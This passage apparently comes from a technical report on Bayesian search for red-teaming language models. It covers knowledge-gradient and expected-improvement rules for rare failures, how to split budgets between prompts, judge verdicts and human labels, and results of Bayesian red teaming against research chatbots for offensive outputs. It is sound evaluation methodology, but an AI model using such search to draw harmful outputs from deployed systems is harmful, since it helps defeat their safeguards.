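Their experiments used a weight of 49 and gave every option the prior Beta(1, β), with β running from 1 to 10. They computed the results exactly for two options and ran 160,000 simulations for ten. As β rose and successes became rarer, KG got worse, eventually falling behind a greedy rule that always takes the option with the highest mean. KG also did badly with priors such as Beta(0.02, 1), where most options almost never succeed but a few succeed often, much as a red team would expect of its prompts.

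They tested three remedies:

- *Non-dominated KG* forbids dominated choices and otherwise follows KG.
- *Positive KG* credits the leader with upward moves too, by asking how likely it is to rise by as much as its present lead.
- *KG-index* scores each option separately. It finds the highest charge per try at which the option would still be worth trying, if the team could learn from only one more result.

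Positive KG, non-dominated KG and KG-index all beat ordinary KG when successes were rare. Positive KG did better than non-dominated KG, which suggests that the lopsided counting also causes mistakes when no option is dominated. KG-index was robust across the priors.

These results transfer only partly to a red team that cares about its final report. With one try left, testing the second prompt in the example is correct, because no result on the first could change which prompt the team hands in. The loss comes from repeating that reasoning when many tries remain. The first two remedies also leave the values in the earlier table at zero, because no prompt there is dominated and a flag on the incumbent would raise its mean by only 0.06, far less than its lead of 0.29. KG-index does rank the prompts. With many tries left, a prompt's index is close to the mean it would have after one more flag,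 which is 0.36 for the incumbent, 0.34 for a prompt from the clustered prior and 0.10 for a prompt from the other prior.

Edwards and colleagues conjecture that EI avoids dominated choices because it gives the leader a positive value unless the leader's true value is known exactly, but they did not test this.

### Why six tries can be worth more than six times one

The first piece of information can be less valuable than later ones, as economists have known since a 1984 paper by Radner and Stiglitz. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) explains why. If one action is clearly best given current beliefs, a little information will shift those beliefs without making another action better, so it changes no decision and has no value.

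A red team meets this problem as soon as it sets a standard for reporting. Suppose that 2% of prompts fail half the time and the rest never fail. The judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and its errors are independent. It flags a failing prompt 47.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.05) and a safe one 5% of the time, so each flag multiplies the odds that the prompt is a failing one by 9.5:

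| Flags in a row | Chance that the prompt is a failing one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 65% |
| 3 | 95% |

In this example, a correct report gains 1 point and a false report loses 1 point, so the team reports a prompt only when the report has a better than 50% chance of being correct. One result can't raise the chance that high, so a single try is worth nothing, but two tries can lead to a report. The next table shows the expected gain when the team commits to a fixed number of tries on one prompt.

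| Tries | Total value | Value per try |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.0021 | 0.0010 |
| 3 | 0.0021 | 0.0007 |
| 4 | 0.0050 | 0.0013 |
| 5 | 0.0079 | 0.0016 |
| 6 | 0.0100 | 0.0017 |
| 7 | 0.0109 | 0.0016 |

The total follows the same S-curve as repeated tries on prompt B in the earlier three-prompt example. The third try on B adds little because two flags out of three leave the chance barely above 50%. Powell and Ryzhov show that the shape depends on the noise. In their example, an option trails by 5 and its value has a standard deviation of 1.5. When the noise has a standard deviation of 1, each extra measurement adds less than the one before, but when it is 2.5, the first few measurements add almost nothing.

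*Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information* (Frazier and Powell, 2010) proves that the curve eventually flattens, once each option has enough measurements. Before that point, spreading a budget evenly over many options that look identical at the start can be a mistake, and it is often better to ignore some of them completely. In one of the paper's examples, a team has 50 measurements to divide among up to 50 options. If the noise is low, the team should measure all 50 once. If the noise is 32 times higher, it should pick about eight options arbitrarily and ignore the rest, even though the best option is probably among those it ignores.

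Powell and Ryzhov describe a version of KG for such cases, called *KG(\*)*. For each option, it finds the number of repeats with the highest average value per try, and it ranks the options by that average:

KG(\*)(x) = max over n of (value of n tries on x)/n

In the table above, the best n is 6, which gives the prompt a score of 0.0017. Ordinary KG would give it zero. For the untried prompts at Beta(0.02, 1.98), the best n is 1, so KG(\*) gives the same score as ordinary KG.

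KG(\*) values the batch as though the team had to finish it, but a real team can stop after a clean answer. This weakness matters a great deal when failures are rare. If the team tries the prompt once and makes the other five tries only if the first is flagged, it gains 0.0063 from an average of 1.3 tries, nearly three times as much per try as with the full batch. KG(\*) also assumes the budget can cover the batches it recommends. Powell and Ryzhov suggest replacing the best n with a number the team tunes in simulations of its own problem.

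The S-curve also limits the theoretical guarantees for KG. *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (Wang and Powell, 2016) derives a performance bound for KG with a limited number of tries, but the bound assumes that information has diminishing returns. The paper shows that this assumption holds with two options and gives conditions for other cases. A problem in which the first try is worth nothing and the second is worth something violates the assumption.

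### A Gaussian process with almost no flags

So far the beliefs about different prompts have been unrelated. A Gaussian process shares information between similar prompts, which ought to help, but it needs some variation in the scores to learn from. With a failure rate of 1%, a starting sample of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of containing no failures. Software usually estimates the kernel's settings from the scores. If every score is zero, the best-fitting prior variance is also zero, which would mean that all prompts are equally safe. The scores then provide no evidence about which kinds of similarity matter.

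Fixing the settings in advance avoids the collapse but doesn't help the search decide where to look. Suppose every prompt starts with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.10, and all answers so far are clean. The tried prompts then have means of about 0.005. EI is 0.042 for an untried prompt unrelated to any of them and 0.039 for an untried prompt with a correlation of 0.5 to one of them. About two-thirds of this small gap comes from the prompts' different standard deviations, which depend only on which prompts the team has tried, not on the answers.

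EI therefore picks the prompts least like those already tried. In two or three dimensions, this at least covers the space evenly. In a text embedding with thousands of dimensions, most untried prompts can be about equally far from everything tried, so the choice is close to random.

The first flag then has the opposite effect. The flagged prompt's mean jumps to about 0.50. A rewording of it with a correlation of 0.8 now has an EI of 0.005, while an unrelated prompt's EI drops to 0.000000007. After a single flag, the search narrows from all prompts to those near the flagged one. This helps if failures cluster by meaning, but otherwise the next tries go to harmless rewordings.

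### How bad is the normal approximation?

The Gaussian process formulas treat yes-or-no results as if they had normally distributed noise. At a failure rate of 1%, this approximation works for one part of the calculation but fails badly for another.

Under the clustered prior, the belief about an untried prompt is Beta(0.02, 1.98). A normal belief with the same mean and variance has a standard deviation of 0.057, and the noise in one result has an average variance of 0.0066, so the normal update moves the mean one-third of the way to a new result. This gives the same means as the beta belief. After a flag, for example, both means are 0.01 + 0.99/3 = 0.34.

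The normal version underestimates the chance that the next result will raise the mean above the incumbent's 0.30. That result will put the mean at 0.34 with a probability of 1% and at 0.007 otherwise. The normal version replaces these two outcomes with a bell curve that has a standard deviation of 0.033, which places 0.30 almost nine standard deviations from the center.

| | Beta belief | Normal approximation |
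|---|---|---|
| Mean after a flag | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| EI against 0.30 | 0.0019 | 0.000000002 |
| KG against 0.30 | 0.0004 | 4 × 10⁻²¹ |

The values used to choose prompts are wrong by a factor of about a million for EI and 10¹⁷ for KG. LogEI, which avoids rounding EI to zero, would not fix this, because it precisely computes the wrong quantity. The error shrinks values most for prompts with low means and a small chance of being very bad, which are the ones a red team most wants to find. If it shrank every prompt's value equally, it might do no harm.

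More data on a prompt helps slowly. After 100 tries and one flag, a normal estimate of the flag rate still puts about 16% of its probability below zero. A common rule of thumb is to use the normal approximation only when at least 5 to 10 flags are expected, which at a 1% flag rate means 500 to 1,000 tries on a single prompt.

### Giving the search something to learn from

*Graded scores* are the simplest remedy. A judge that rates answers from 0 to 1 can separate a firm refusal from an answer that complies on minor points. If the model fails on a prompt 2% of the time, five yes-or-no results will all be clean 90% of the time. Suppose the clean answers to that prompt average 0.20 on the judge's scale, those to a safe prompt average 0.10, and both have a standard deviation of 0.10. The average of five answers would then separate the two prompts by more than two standard errors. Graded scores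 also fit the normal formulas better. They help only if near misses predict real failures. A judge might give 0.20 to a polite refusal and 0.10 to a curt one, and the search would then favor prompts that produce polite refusals.

*Informative priors* help by making prompts differ before the search begins. Suppose tests of an earlier model suggest that 5% of the prompts in the pool cause failures 15% of the time on average, and that the rest do so about 0.26% of the time, which keeps the overall rate at 1%. If α + β is 2 for both groups, one flag would put a prompt from either group ahead of the incumbent at 0.30. KG is 0.02 for a prompt in the risky group and 0.00009 for a prompt in the other. This large difference comes entirely from the earlier tests. If the new model fails on different prompts, the same prior will keep the search away from them for a long time.

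*Starting examples* give the surrogate some failures to compare with the clean answers. Five random prompts have only a 5% chance of producing a failure at this rate, so people have to supply known failures from manual red-teaming or incident reports. These examples cover only kinds of failure that someone has already found, so the team should keep some of its tries for prompts that resemble none of them.

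### Versions of KG built for yes-or-no results

Wang, Wang and Powell (2015), in *The Knowledge Gradient with Logistic Belief Models for Binary Classification*, combine yes-or-no results with information sharing. They describe each option by a list of features x and model its chance of success as

p(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−w·x))

where w is a list of unknown weights, one per feature. Every result changes the beliefs about w and so changes the estimates for all the options. With only two possible results, KG needs just two trial updates per candidate:

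KG(x) = P(flag) × (highest p after a flag) + P(clean) × (highest p after a clean answer) − (highest p now)

The exact update has no simple formula, so a normal distribution approximates the beliefs about the weights w. A normal distribution is more reasonable for the weights than for the probabilities themselves, and approximating the weights keeps every probability between 0 and 1.

*Optimal Learning for Sequential Decision Making for Expensive Cost Functions* (Wang, Wang and Powell, 2017), by the same team, compares this version of KG with EI, random choice and several other rules. Each rule had 30 measurements, and the researchers averaged the results over 100 runs on artificial data and public datasets on subjects such as breast cancer and blood donation. KG did best in most cases, especially early on, and usually beat EI, even though EI started with a fit to five examples. The researchers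 attribute this to EI not considering how the next result will change the beliefs.

The tests were easier than a red-teaming search would be. All the results came from a logistic model, the same kind that the method assumes. In the artificial data, the weights came from a distribution symmetric around zero, so successes were about as common as failures. A logistic model also assumes that the chance of success rises steadily in one direction, which suits a pool where prompts get worse as some feature increases but not one with several separate clusters of failures. Even with information sharing, KG can be zero if the same prompt would rank first after either result.

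The threshold experiments by Cashore and colleagues also support one-step rules, since KG came close to optimal on a task that resembles a red team's decision whether to report a prompt. But KG's performance depends on how often one result can change a classification. In the example with 2% failing prompts, a single result never moves a prompt above the 50% threshold, so KG starts at zero there too.

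With the same model and judge, KG becomes positive from the first try if the threshold for acting on a flag is low enough. Suppose a first flag leads only to a closer look, and the loss from a wasted look is one-ninth of the gain from a confirmed failure. The team should then act on any prompt with more than a 10% probability of being a failing one. One flag raises that probability to 16%, so a single try is worth about 0.004, more than twice the value per try of the best fixed batch under the stricter rule.

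## How should a budget be split between new prompts, repeats and human checks?

A red team can spend its next dollar in four ways, each of which reduces a different uncertainty. It can try a new prompt, get another answer to a prompt it has already tried, get another verdict from the judge on an existing answer, or pay a person to label that answer.

| Purchase | What the team learns about | What stays uncertain |
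|---|---|---|
| A new prompt | Which prompts in the pool cause failures | How often this prompt does |
| Another answer to an old prompt | The prompt's failure probability | The judge's errors on such answers |
| Another verdict on the same answer | Random variation in the judge's verdicts | Persistent judge errors |
| A human label | Whether this answer is a failure | How the target would answer next time |

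For estimating how often the model fails on average, new prompts are usually the better buy. If a team tries M prompts R times each, the variance of its estimate is

(variance between prompts) / M + (variance between answers to one prompt) / (M × R)

With M × R fixed, the second term doesn't change, so the team should make M as large as it can. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) measures these variances on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Differences between questions explained about 80% of the variance, so its budgeting method used every available question before adding rewordings. That test involved no judge, but *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) finds a similar trade-off for judges, in which more items reduce the variance between items and more repeats reduce part of the noise between calls.

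Repeats matter more when the team cares about particular prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that many harmful outputs are rare for a given prompt but would still occur at deployment scale. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) studies how to choose which prompts to repeat among those that have not yet produced a failure, based on a few early tries and the structure that prompts share.

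### Value per unit cost

Expected improvement (EI) can't compare the four ways to spend the budget. Suppose the objective is the score a person would give. A judge's verdict isn't an observation of that score, so it can never raise the best human score on record. As Frazier explains, EI is therefore zero for every source except the objective itself, and the search would buy only human labels, however cheap the judge. Lam, Allaire and Willcox used EI to choose what to test, as if the true objective would be observed, and used a separate rule to choose the source.

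The knowledge gradient doesn't need a workaround, because it counts how much a result changes the team's final choice, whatever the source of the result. Poloczek, Wang and Frazier (2017), in *Multi-Information Source Optimization*, extend KG to several sources with different prices, noise levels and biases. Applied to prompts, their method works as follows:

1. Describe the true value g(x) of each prompt with a Gaussian process. Source 0, here a person, observes g(x) without bias, though perhaps with noise.
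2. Give every other source ℓ its own bias δ(ℓ, x), described by a separate Gaussian process with a mean of zero. The source's average score is then f(ℓ, x) = g(x) + δ(ℓ, x).
3. Combine these into one surrogate, so that a score from any source updates the beliefs about g. The covariance between two scores is k₀(x, x′), plus kℓ(x, x′) if both come from the same source ℓ.
4. For every pair of source and prompt, compute KG divided by the price c(ℓ, x).
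5. Buy the pair with the highest value, update the surrogate, and repeat until the money runs out. Then return the prompt with the highest posterior mean for g.

The quantity in step 4 is

(E[highest mean of g after buying ℓ at x] − highest mean of g now) / c(ℓ, x)

The exact KG formula for correlated prompts still applies, with one change. The amount by which a score from source ℓ at x moves the mean for x′ is now

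σ̃(x′) = Cov(g(x′), f(ℓ, x)) / √(Var(f(ℓ, x)) + λℓ²)

where λℓ is the noise in one score from that source. Without the division by price, the search would always consult the true objective, because no other source is more informative about it.

In the earlier three-prompt example, B had a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.20, and trailed A by 0.10. Suppose the judge's bias has a standard deviation of 0.15, and each score from the judge or a person has noise of 0.10. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) gives example prices of $0.01 for a model's verdict and $5 for a human judgment. The table shows the values if B's mean stays at 0.40 after each verdict.

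| Judge scores for B so far | KG of another verdict | Per dollar | KG of a human label | Per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.022 | 2.2 | 0.032 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 0.00009 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.0000001 | 0.00001 | 0.008 | 0.002 |

The search collects two verdicts from the judge and then selects a human label. By then, most of the remaining uncertainty about B comes from the judge's bias, which more verdicts can't reduce.

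The zero-mean bias in step 2 fits a judge poorly when failures are rare, because almost all of the judge's errors are then false flags. The method also allows a nonzero constant mean, which the software can estimate from the data. Poloczek and colleagues also describe a version in which sources within a group share part of their bias. A red team with three judges built on similar models would need that version, or the search would treat their shared mistakes as three independent judgments.

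Like ordinary KG, the method looks only one step ahead, and *Why Non-myopic Bayesian Optimization is Promising and How Far Should We Look-ahead?* (2019) objects that it therefore ignores the remaining budget. Dividing by price has nonetheless spread to other problems, such as searches that can measure several objectives separately at different prices (*Knowledge Gradient for Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Decoupled Evaluations*, 2023).

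### How the multi-source method performed

Poloczek and colleagues compared their method, the multi-source KG, with Lam's EI-based method and with a method that chooses tests by how much they reduce uncertainty about the location of the optimum. On a two-dimensional test function, the true objective cost 1,000 per query and a slightly distorted copy cost 1. The multi-source KG typically came close to the optimum within 5 to 10 queries, all of them to the copy. In a noisier version where the true objective cost 50, it queried the copy at first and occasionally queried the true objective after about five queries.

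The most relevant test involved setting stock levels for eight items to maximize a company's simulated daily profit. Three simulations were available, at costs of 0.5, 3.9 and 17.1, and the researchers treated the most expensive one as the truth. The cheapest used a different simulator, whose output differed from the other's by about 6 on average and by up to 31.8, compared with a best possible profit of about 120. Multi-source KG improved on the best starting solution by 26.1 at an average query cost of 54.6. The EI-based method needed about 16 times that cost to match it, because it almost always chose the most expensive simulation.

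Multi-source KG relied on the cheapest simulation for the first 60 to 80 steps. It then started using the middle one, about ten times in the first 150 steps, and in some runs it used the most expensive one once, near the end. A red team would hope for a similar pattern, with the judge narrowing down the candidates and people deciding the close cases. But the simulators gave numerical scores throughout the search space, whereas a judge of rare failures mostly returns "no flag", so a red team may not save the same amount.

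### A budget of 1,000 answers

Suppose a red team has one answer to each of 1,000 prompts, a tenth as many as in the earlier base-rate example, and 5 of the answers are real failures. With the same sensitivity of 90% and false-positive rate of 2%, the judge flags about 24 answers on average, including 4.5 of the real failures. If the judge's errors are independent, judging each flagged answer again and keeping only those flagged twice leaves an average of 4.05 true flags and 0.4 false ones. The second verdicts cost about 24 cents and raise the share of real failures among the flags from 18% to 91%.

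If the errors are persistent, all 20 or so false flags survive the second verdict, and only human labels can remove them.

To compare the purchases in one unit, suppose, as before, that the team gains one point for correctly reporting a failing prompt and loses one for a false report. An answer and a verdict each cost $0.01. The prior is the clustered one used earlier, in which a prompt that has failed once fails again 34% of the time.

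| Next purchase | Points, independent errors | Points per dollar | Points, persistent errors | Points per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second verdict on a flagged answer | 0.150 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Another answer to a flagged prompt, with a verdict | 0.045 | 2.2 | Depends on the answers | |
| A new prompt, with a check if flagged | 0.0037 | 0.18 | 0.0045 | 0.03 |
| Human label on a flagged answer, at $5 | 0.184 | 0.04 | 0.184 | 0.04 |

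A single flag doesn't justify a report, so the row for a new prompt includes the cost and benefit of a follow-up check. This check is a second verdict if the judge's errors are independent and a human label if they are persistent. With persistent errors, the value of another answer depends on how much the target varies its wording. If the new answer is nearly the same, the judge will repeat any mistake it made and the team will learn nothing.

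With independent errors, the team should buy second verdicts for all the flagged answers before moving on to more answers. A third verdict on a twice-flagged answer is worth nothing, because even a clean result would leave the chance of a real failure at 51%, and the team would still report the answer. With persistent errors, the team should buy the human label first, although it is the most expensive option.

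A team that doesn't know which kind of error it faces can start by running the judge a second time on all 24 flags, which adds only 24 verdicts. If almost none of the flags disappear, either the judge's errors are persistent or most of the flags are genuine, and having people label a handful will show which.

### How the price of a label changes the best purchase

If the judge's errors are independent, a human label on a twice-flagged answer is worth 0.09 points, because it prevents a false report 9% of the time. New prompts yield 0.18 points per dollar, so the label is the better purchase only if it costs less than about 50 cents. If labels cost less than about 13 cents, the team should skip the second verdict and label every flagged answer, because each second verdict has a 10% chance of discarding a real failure.

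In practice, a human check can cost less or more than the 50-cent threshold. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) timed 21 people as they judged the harmlessness of model answers. A judgment alone took 56 seconds on average, and a judgment with spoken reasoning took about six minutes. At $30 an hour, the first costs 47 cents and the second about $3.

The cost of each answer and the penalty for a false report matter as much as the price of a label. If each answer comes from a long $5 agent run, failures are expensive to replace, so labeling every flag is worthwhile at up to about $29 per label. A higher penalty also makes labels more valuable. If a false report loses nine points instead of one, a label on a twice-flagged answer is worth 0.81 points. That makes the label a better buy than a new prompt, even if it costs $5 and answers are cheap.

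*A Coin Flip for Safety*, the audit that labeled only flagged answers, used its labels much as this example suggests. The auditors labeled 2,370 answers themselves and bought the other 4,272 labels from a commercial service. When they reviewed 90 of the purchased labels, they agreed with 95%. If people wrongly confirm 5% of the 20 false flags in the example, about one false report will get through, so a team may want a second person to read the confirmed cases.

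### Labels for estimating a rate

A team that wants the overall failure rate should distribute its labels differently. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive how often to buy an expensive rating H alongside a cheap rating G. Let MSE be the average squared difference between the two ratings, and let c(H) and c(G) be their prices. If the team labels a random share of answers, the best share is

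√( (c(G)/c(H)) × MSE / (Var(H) − MSE) )

If MSE is about as large as Var(H) or larger, the cheap rating doesn't help and the team should label everything.

The raw verdicts in the 1,000-answer example fall into that second case. They are wrong on 2.0% of answers, while Var(H) is 0.5%. A judge that never flagged anything would make fewer errors. But the team can replace each verdict with the probability of failure it implies, which is 18% for a flagged answer and 0.05% for an unflagged one. MSE then drops to 0.42%, and the formula gives 10% as the share of answers to label. This costs about 13% less than using labels alone for the same precision.

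Angelopoulos and colleagues also derive a better policy, which labels answers more often where the judge is more likely to be wrong. The chance of labeling an answer is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on it. In the example with 1,000 answers, that means labeling 61% of flagged answers (about 15) and 3.6% of unflagged ones (about 35). This costs 78% less than using labels alone. Most of the labels go to unflagged answers because a missed failure there would change the estimate a lot. A team that only wants confirmed failures would skip the unflagged ones.

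These savings assume that the team knows the judge's error rates. In experiments on real data, the active policy needed about 40% of the usual budget to reach a set precision on Chatbot Arena, a collection of comparisons between chatbots, but the "expensive" rater there was a majority vote of ten calls to another language model. On a question-answering dataset with human labels, the active policy was only slightly better than random labeling.

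According to *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), the share of the variance that comes from calibrating the judge should equal the share of the budget spent on labels. In its example of 1,000 prompts and 50 labels, calibration caused about 90% of the variance, so the paper concludes that the study bought too few labels. That conclusion holds only if a label costs less than 180 times as much as a judged answer. Above that price, the 50 labels already take more than 90% of the budget, and by the same rule the study should have judged more answers instead.

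Estimating the judge's error rates directly is harder when failures are rare. Feng and colleagues simulate a test with 100 human labels and 10,000 verdicts, and find that every practical method falls well short of one given the exact error rates. In the example here, estimating the false-positive rate from 100 labeled acceptable answers would leave a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, almost three times the failure rate. Reducing that error to 0.1 points would take about 20,000 labels.

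Other recent work divides the budget among verdicts only. Saha and colleagues give each new verdict to the answer with the highest ratio of score variance to number of verdicts so far. On 1,000 answers with human ratings, 50,000 verdicts allocated by this method gave about the same worst-case error as 100,000 spread evenly, although the first 20,000 were spread evenly as a warm-up. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds judges with different prices and shows that each answer should go to the judge with the lowest product of price and variance.

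Both methods assume that a judge's errors average zero, and they can make matters worse when that is false. A judge that gives the same wrong score every time has no variance, so Saha's rule stops checking its answers and Lee's rule ranks it above a more accurate judge whose scores vary. A team should use these rules only after human labels have shown that the bias is small. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result by Dorner and Hardt that, with a large budget, labeling more items can be better than relabeling the same ones, under certain assumptions about yes-or-no comparisons.

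### Buying in batches

If an answer takes five seconds, trying 20,000 prompts one at a time takes 28 hours. Trying them in batches of 128 takes about 13 minutes, plus the time to choose the batches.

Making calls together saves time, but none of them can respond to the others' results. In the 1,000-answer example, a team that waits for the first verdicts needs only 24 more. Ordering two verdicts per answer at the start means paying for 2,000 instead of 1,024, which wastes about $10. Ordering human labels at the start as well would cost $5,000, compared with about $122 for labeling only the flagged answers. It therefore makes sense to run cheap calls in large batches and wait for their results before making expensive ones.

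A batch also needs variety. The prompts with the highest individual scores are often rewordings of one another, and their results would largely duplicate each other. *Batch EI* avoids this by rating the whole set at once:

EI(x₁, …, x_q) = E[max(highest of v(x₁), …, v(x_q) − best, 0)]

In the three-prompt example, B has an EI of 0.040 and C has 0.035. Suppose the pool also contains a rewording of B with the same mean and standard deviation, and so the same EI, and a correlation of 0.8 with B. Ranking prompts by their individual EI would select B and its rewording. But that pair has a batch EI of only 0.055, compared with 0.067 for B and C, because B and its rewording tend to succeed or fail together.

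*Batch KG* makes the same change to the knowledge gradient. It is the expected rise in the highest posterior mean after all q results arrive. It can assign value to a pair of tries that are each worthless alone, such as when a report needs two flags. KG(\*) does something similar for repeats on one prompt.

Both formulas take a lot of compute to maximize because the number of possible batches is enormous. Frazier describes a shortcut called the *Constant Liar*, which picks one prompt and then picks the next by assuming the first result equals a constant, usually the current mean. The assumed result lowers the uncertainty about similar prompts, so the next prompt tends to be less similar. More exact methods follow the slope of batch EI and have handled up to 128 simultaneous tests, but they need a continuous search space, so the shortcut is more practical for a fixed prompt pool.

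### When choosing costs more than it saves

Poloczek and colleagues leave their method's computing time out of the comparison because it is negligible next to an expensive simulation. It may not be negligible when a test costs two cents. With Frazier's suggested settings, choosing one test by KG takes at least 11,000 separate searches for the highest posterior mean.

Suppose a policy finds in 10,000 tries what random choice finds in 20,000. It saves one try per choice, so at $0.02 per try it saves money only if each choice costs less than two cents to compute. Two cents covers 36 seconds on a machine that rents for $2 an hour. In a pool of a million prompts, the simulation method for KG would take 17 minutes per choice, even at a trillion updates a second, and cost 56 cents. With agent runs at $5 each, the same calculation would be worthwhile, because each choice would save $5 for 56 cents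 of computing.

When tries are cheap, a team should therefore choose them with a policy that needs little computing time, such as EI over the whole pool or KG over a shortlist. Choosing a large batch at each update also saves computing time. The team can keep the full multi-source calculation for the few dozen flagged answers that it might send to a human for labeling.

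## What has expected improvement achieved in red-teaming experiments?

Lee and colleagues ran the main test of expected improvement (EI) in red-teaming in 2023, using it to find prompts that drew offensive answers from chatbots. They called their method *Bayesian red teaming*. Most of their targets were small research chatbots, such as BlenderBot-3B (3 billion parameters). These were far less capable than current systems, so the failure rates are out of date. The comparisons between ways of choosing prompts are still useful, because later studies have rarely tested EI.

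### Fitting EI to a pool of a million prompts

Two of the chatbot pools held questions that language models had written, a million from Bloom and 500,000 from OPT-66B. The others came from public collections of conversations and held between 63,000 and 116,000 lines each. The judge read each prompt and answer together, and any score above 0, on its scale from −1 to 1, counted as a failure. The search ran as follows:

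1. Try 50 random prompts.
2. Pick up to 1,000 past results that differ from one another as much as possible, and fit a Gaussian process to them using sentence embeddings.
3. Compute EI for the untried prompts and keep the 200 with the highest values.
4. From those, choose 10 whose scores are uncertain and, according to the surrogate, not closely related.
5. Try all 10, then return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

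Step 2 is there because the computation needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of results, so using all 20,000 would take about 8,000 times as much computation as using 1,000. With these shortcuts, a full search of the 116,000-prompt pool took three hours on one graphics card.

To keep the failures varied, Lee and colleagues subtracted a penalty from each score:

objective(x) = score(x) − λ × overlap(x)

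The overlap measures how many words and word pairs a prompt shares with the prompts that have already produced failures. The software can compute it without trying the prompt, so the penalty lowers the surrogate's mean without changing its standard deviation. The penalty's weight λ rises by 1% after any batch that leaves the failures too similar, and falls when they are more varied than necessary.

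For the basic method, the researchers set the limit so that EI's failures would be slightly more varied than those from random choice. On the Bloom pool, the overlap score, which measures shared words, was 50.8 for EI and 51.6 for random choice, so EI wasn't just finding rewordings of one successful prompt. This measure is crude, though, because two prompts can share no words and still expose the same fault.

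### Why the incumbent stops at zero

Ordinary EI suits a search for the single worst prompt. If an early prompt scores 0.90, a new one that would score 0.50 earns no credit, even though it is a failure that the team would like to know about. Lee and colleagues avoided this by counting every score above zero as zero when they set the incumbent:

best = the highest value of min(score, 0) − λ × overlap among the tried prompts

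Without the penalty, "best" stays at zero once the search has found a failure, however extreme later failures are. The table shows the effect on two untried prompts after an early score of 0.90.

| Untried prompt | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of failure | EI without the cap | EI with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely failure | 0.30 | 0.20 | 93% | 0.00008 | 0.31 |
| Uncertain prompt | 0.10 | 0.40 | 60% | 0.0034 | 0.21 |

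With the cap, the search tries the likely failure instead of the uncertain prompt, which it would otherwise choose because only that prompt has much chance of beating 0.90. The cap also limits the effect of lucky scores, since none can push "best" above zero.

The capped formula doesn't quite maximize the number of failures, because it still rewards higher scores. A near-certain failure with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05 has an EI of 0.20. A prompt with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.40 has a higher EI, 0.31, although it has only a 73% chance of failing. When a prompt will probably fail, its EI is close to its mean (0.31 against 0.30 in the earlier example of a likely failure). So once a search is going well, using capped EI is almost the same as trying the prompt with the highest predicted score.

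### What 20,000 tries found

The table shows the percentage of 20,000 tries on BlenderBot-3B that the judge flagged. "Ranking" is a much simpler method. A classifier that takes little compute scores the offensiveness of every prompt in the pool, and the team tries the 20,000 highest-scoring prompts, without using the target's answers to choose them. "EI plus classifier" gives the surrogate the same classifier score as an extra feature. The ceiling estimates the best result any method could get from the pool, based on the pool's size and the random rate.

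| Pool | Random | EI | Ranking | EI plus classifier | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom questions | 0.8 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 12.4 | 40 |
| OPT-66B questions | 4.2 | 11.4 | 41.5 | 52.5 | 100 |
| ConvAI2 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 2.8 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 7.2 | 8.8 |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 25.2 | 50.2 | 57.2 | 57.5 | 79 |

EI beat random choice on every pool. On the Bloom questions, that meant about 2,060 flagged answers instead of 160.

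EI found about two-thirds of the flaggable prompts in ConvAI2 after trying a sixth of the pool, which is a good result for a search that started with 50 random prompts. Its flagged share was 4.3%, compared with 10.3% on the Bloom questions, but ConvAI2 contained only about 1,280 prompts that the judge would flag, so even a perfect search that found them all would have had a flagged share of 6.4%.

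EI did worst, relative to what was possible, on the OPT-66B questions, where it flagged 11.4% and a perfect search could have flagged everything. With GODEL-large, another research chatbot, it flagged 40.8% on the same pool, although random choice did only slightly better than before, at 5.9%. So the gain from EI can vary a lot between targets, even with the same prompts.

### How much the cheap classifier contributed

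Simple ranking beat plain EI on three of the five pools, including the OPT-66B questions, where it scored 41.5% to EI's 11.4%. A red team that already has a decent prompt classifier should try ranking before building a surrogate.

Adding EI to the classifier raised results from 7.8% to 12.4% and from 41.5% to 52.5% on the two pools of generated questions, but by at most 0.7 points on the three conversation pools. The conversation gains were small partly because ranking had already found about three-quarters of the flaggable prompts in ConvAI2 and Empathetic Dialogues, which left less room for improvement. That doesn't explain the result on Bot Adversarial Dialogue, which could have risen from 57% to 79%. The pattern was the same with GODEL-large, where EI added 8.7 and 11.1 points on the generated questions and between 0.1 and 0.7 points on the conversation pools.

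For all these figures, the classifier and the judge were the same model, applied first to the prompt alone and then to the prompt and answer together. An offensive prompt could therefore raise the judge's score even if the chatbot's answer was fine. Lee and colleagues partly addressed this by removing every prompt that the classifier considered offensive and rerunning the search on two pools. On the filtered Bloom questions, EI plus the classifier kept its advantage, flagging 6.4%, against 3.1% for ranking and 0.6% for random choice. On filtered ConvAI2, EI and ranking tied at 3.4%.

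In an experiment with GPT-3, ranking prompts by their toxicity worked worse than choosing them at random. The task was to continue a piece of text, and the judge scored only the continuation for toxicity. Over 10,000 tries, the judge flagged 24.0% of continuations with ranking and 34.1% with random choice. With EI, it flagged 50.6% when the surrogate didn't use the prompt's toxicity score and 59.1% when it did. A surrogate can learn from the answers how the prompt's score relates to failure on a given task, while a fixed ranking relies on an assumption about that relationship.

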